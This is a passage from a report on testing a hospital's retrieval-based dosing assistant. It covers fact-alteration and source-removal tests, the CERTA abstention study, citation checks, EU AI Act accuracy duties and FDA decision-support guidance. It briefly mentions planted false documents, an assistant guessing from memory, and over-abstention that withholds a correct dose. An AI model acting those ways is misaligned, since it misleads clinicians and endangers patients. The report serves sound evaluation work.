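The result also applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. Only five or six of 300 certified answers would concern recently changed information. To support a rate below 1% for that group, the hospital would need about 300 certified answers from it alone.

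### Change a fact in the source

Labelled questions show how often the assistant is wrong, but not whether its right answers come from the documents. The hospital can check this by changing the current zelphane limit from 20 mg to 17 mg in a separate copy of the document store. The new value should be plausible but appear nowhere else. Staff must never have access to the altered copy.

The hospital then asks the question in all five wordings.

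| Answers after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 17 mg every time | The assistant uses the current table |
| 20 mg every time | It answers from memory, or another document contains the original value |
| 40 mg every time | It still finds the old table |
| Different doses | The wording determines which source it uses |

Consistency alone can't distinguish the first three rows. A system that answers 20 mg from memory would pass every ordinary test today, but it would still answer 20 mg after the hospital lowered the limit. Passing this test shows that the system follows the document, but not that the document is right.

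### Remove the source

If no document contains the answer, the assistant should say so. The hospital can test this by deleting both zelphane tables, or by deleting only the lines about kidney disease. The second test is harder for the assistant because the remaining text still looks relevant. These tests matter because the model often guessed from memory in the earlier experiments with empty retrieval.

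An assistant that always answered "I don't know" would pass, so the hospital needs to report both how often the assistant abstains when the source is missing and how often it answers correctly when the source is there.

Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, ran a small experiment of this kind. They paired 30 questions with three texts each: one with the answer, one with the answering sentences removed and one about something else. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-Small-3.1 chose from multiple-choice options that included "I don't know". The researchers compared plain RAG with three versions of their own system, CERTA (Certainty Enhanced RAG for Trustworthy Answers):

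- CERTA-0 asks the model to be honest about its certainty.
- CERTA-1 also gives the model a score for how similar the question and the text are in meaning.
- CERTA-2 takes the CERTA-1 answer, compares it with the text and with the question, and gives the model these additional scores before it answers again.

Plain RAG produced "I don't know" 106 times, CERTA-0 124 times, CERTA-1 149 times and CERTA-2 142 times. The paper gives these as counts out of 240, but 90 pairs and two models make 180 runs per version, and its other counts fit 180. Out of 180, the share of "I don't know" answers rose from 59% with plain RAG to 83% with CERTA-1.

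The effect of removing the answer is more relevant to a hospital. For each combination the paper reports, the table shows how many of the 30 questions got an answer other than "I don't know".

| Model and version | Text contains the answer | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain RAG | 22 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1, CERTA-1 | 12 | 6 |
| Mistral, plain RAG | 19 | 8 |
| Mistral, CERTA-2 | 11 | 3 |

With plain RAG, GPT-4.1 answered 22 questions when the text contained the information it needed and 19 after the researchers had removed that information. CERTA-1 reduced the 19 to 6, but it also reduced the 22 to 12. Di Scala and colleagues consider much of this caution appropriate because most of their questions concern preferences, opinions or morals. But in a hospital, withholding a dose that is in the current table would be a failure.

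Only six of the 30 questions were factual, and two of those had no answer (one was "What is the meaning of life?"). On factual questions with complete or unrelated texts, GPT-4.1 responded appropriately in 43 of 48 runs and Mistral in 37 of 48. The paper gives no separate figure for factual questions with the answer removed, which is the case closest to a missing dosing table. Di Scala and colleagues acknowledge that offering "I don't know" as an option makes abstaining easier than it would be in free text. They did not test the system with users.

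CERTA's scores measure similarity of meaning, so they would probably miss an outdated dosing table, as other checks of relevance do.

### Check dates and citations

To deal with outdated sources more directly, the hospital should give every document in the store an owner, an approval date and a status. When it approves a new dosing table, it should withdraw the old one from the search. Sorting by date isn't enough, because a leaflet reprinted last week may copy a dose from ten years ago.

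Each answer should cite the passage it rests on. A program can check whether the answer's dose and unit appear in that passage, and a pharmacist can check whether the passage refers to the right patients. The pharmacist's check catches an assistant that finds the correct table but takes the dose for healthy adults when the question is about other patients. Neither check would catch a misprint in the source, so the most dangerous doses should also be checked against a second source that wasn't copied from the first.

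These checks continue after launch. The hospital should also review a random sample of released answers, because pharmacists who review only the answers that the gate withholds will never see a consistent error. It should repeat the full test whenever the model, the search or an important set of documents changes. It should also keep the assistant's own answers out of the document store, because the assistant could later retrieve one of its mistakes and cite it as evidence.

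### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's main rule on accuracy, in the European Commission's *Article 15* page, applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Article sets no minimum figure, but the Commission's *Recital 74* says the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

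Article 15 also requires systems to "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle, meaning that their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must hold up over time. An assistant whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% within a year would be a clearer problem under this rule than one that sometimes gave different answers to two wordings of the same question. A separate paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". A paraphrase test could help demonstrate this resilience, though the Article doesn't mention one. Nothing in the Article allows consistency to replace accuracy.

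The Article also covers two risks that apply to document stores. Systems must resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate their outputs, which seems to include planting false documents. Systems that keep learning after launch must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) names medical devices among the products with the later date. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which may include some hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

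Whether the assistant is a medical device depends largely on what its provider intends it to do, so the hospital needs legal advice. The rules may also change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical device law and amend the Annex I list.

### What US law requires

US law excludes some software for health professionals from the rules on medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets this exclusion. The guidance is not binding, but the conditions it interprets are law. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the text, lists four:

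- The software does not process medical images, or signals from tests or monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient details, clinical guidelines or approved drug labels.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

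The last condition matters most for a consistency gate. An assistant that displayed only "20 mg, consistency 100%" would probably fail it, because a pharmacist could not tell where the dose came from. Showing the current table would help to meet it.

Software that gives one specific instruction normally fails the third condition, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy may cover a dose limit. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will consider time pressure and the level of automation when it applies the fourth condition, so a version for emergency wards could face stricter treatment. The exclusion does not cover software that gives recommendations directly to patients.

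This guidance helps determine whether the device rules apply, but it does not set a standard for how accurate or consistent an answer must be. Most of the hospital's procedure is therefore advice, and some parts are better supported than others.

| Practice | Legal status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure accuracy and state it in the instructions | EU duty for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Consistent errors can't be found without correct answers |
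| Compare answers across wordings | Not named in Article 15 | Experiments on many question sets |
| Withhold inconsistent answers | Not named in Article 15 | Cut the error rate by a third in finance, without live retrieval |
| Show staff the source | Helps to meet a condition of the US exclusion | Reduced reliance on wrong answers in an experiment on general-knowledge questions |
| Disclose the three fields | Advice | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues, who did not test its effect on users |
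| Remove the source | Advice | Small experiment by Di Scala and colleagues |
| Change a fact, check dates and citations | Advice | Reasoning from how retrieval works |

Before staff rely on the assistant, the hospital can run it in the background for a few months, because good results for each part wouldn't prove that the combination works in that hospital. Pharmacists would answer questions as usual and compare their answers with the assistant's afterwards. This would show how many answers the gate withholds on a busy night and which errors it would have released, without exposing patients to those errors.
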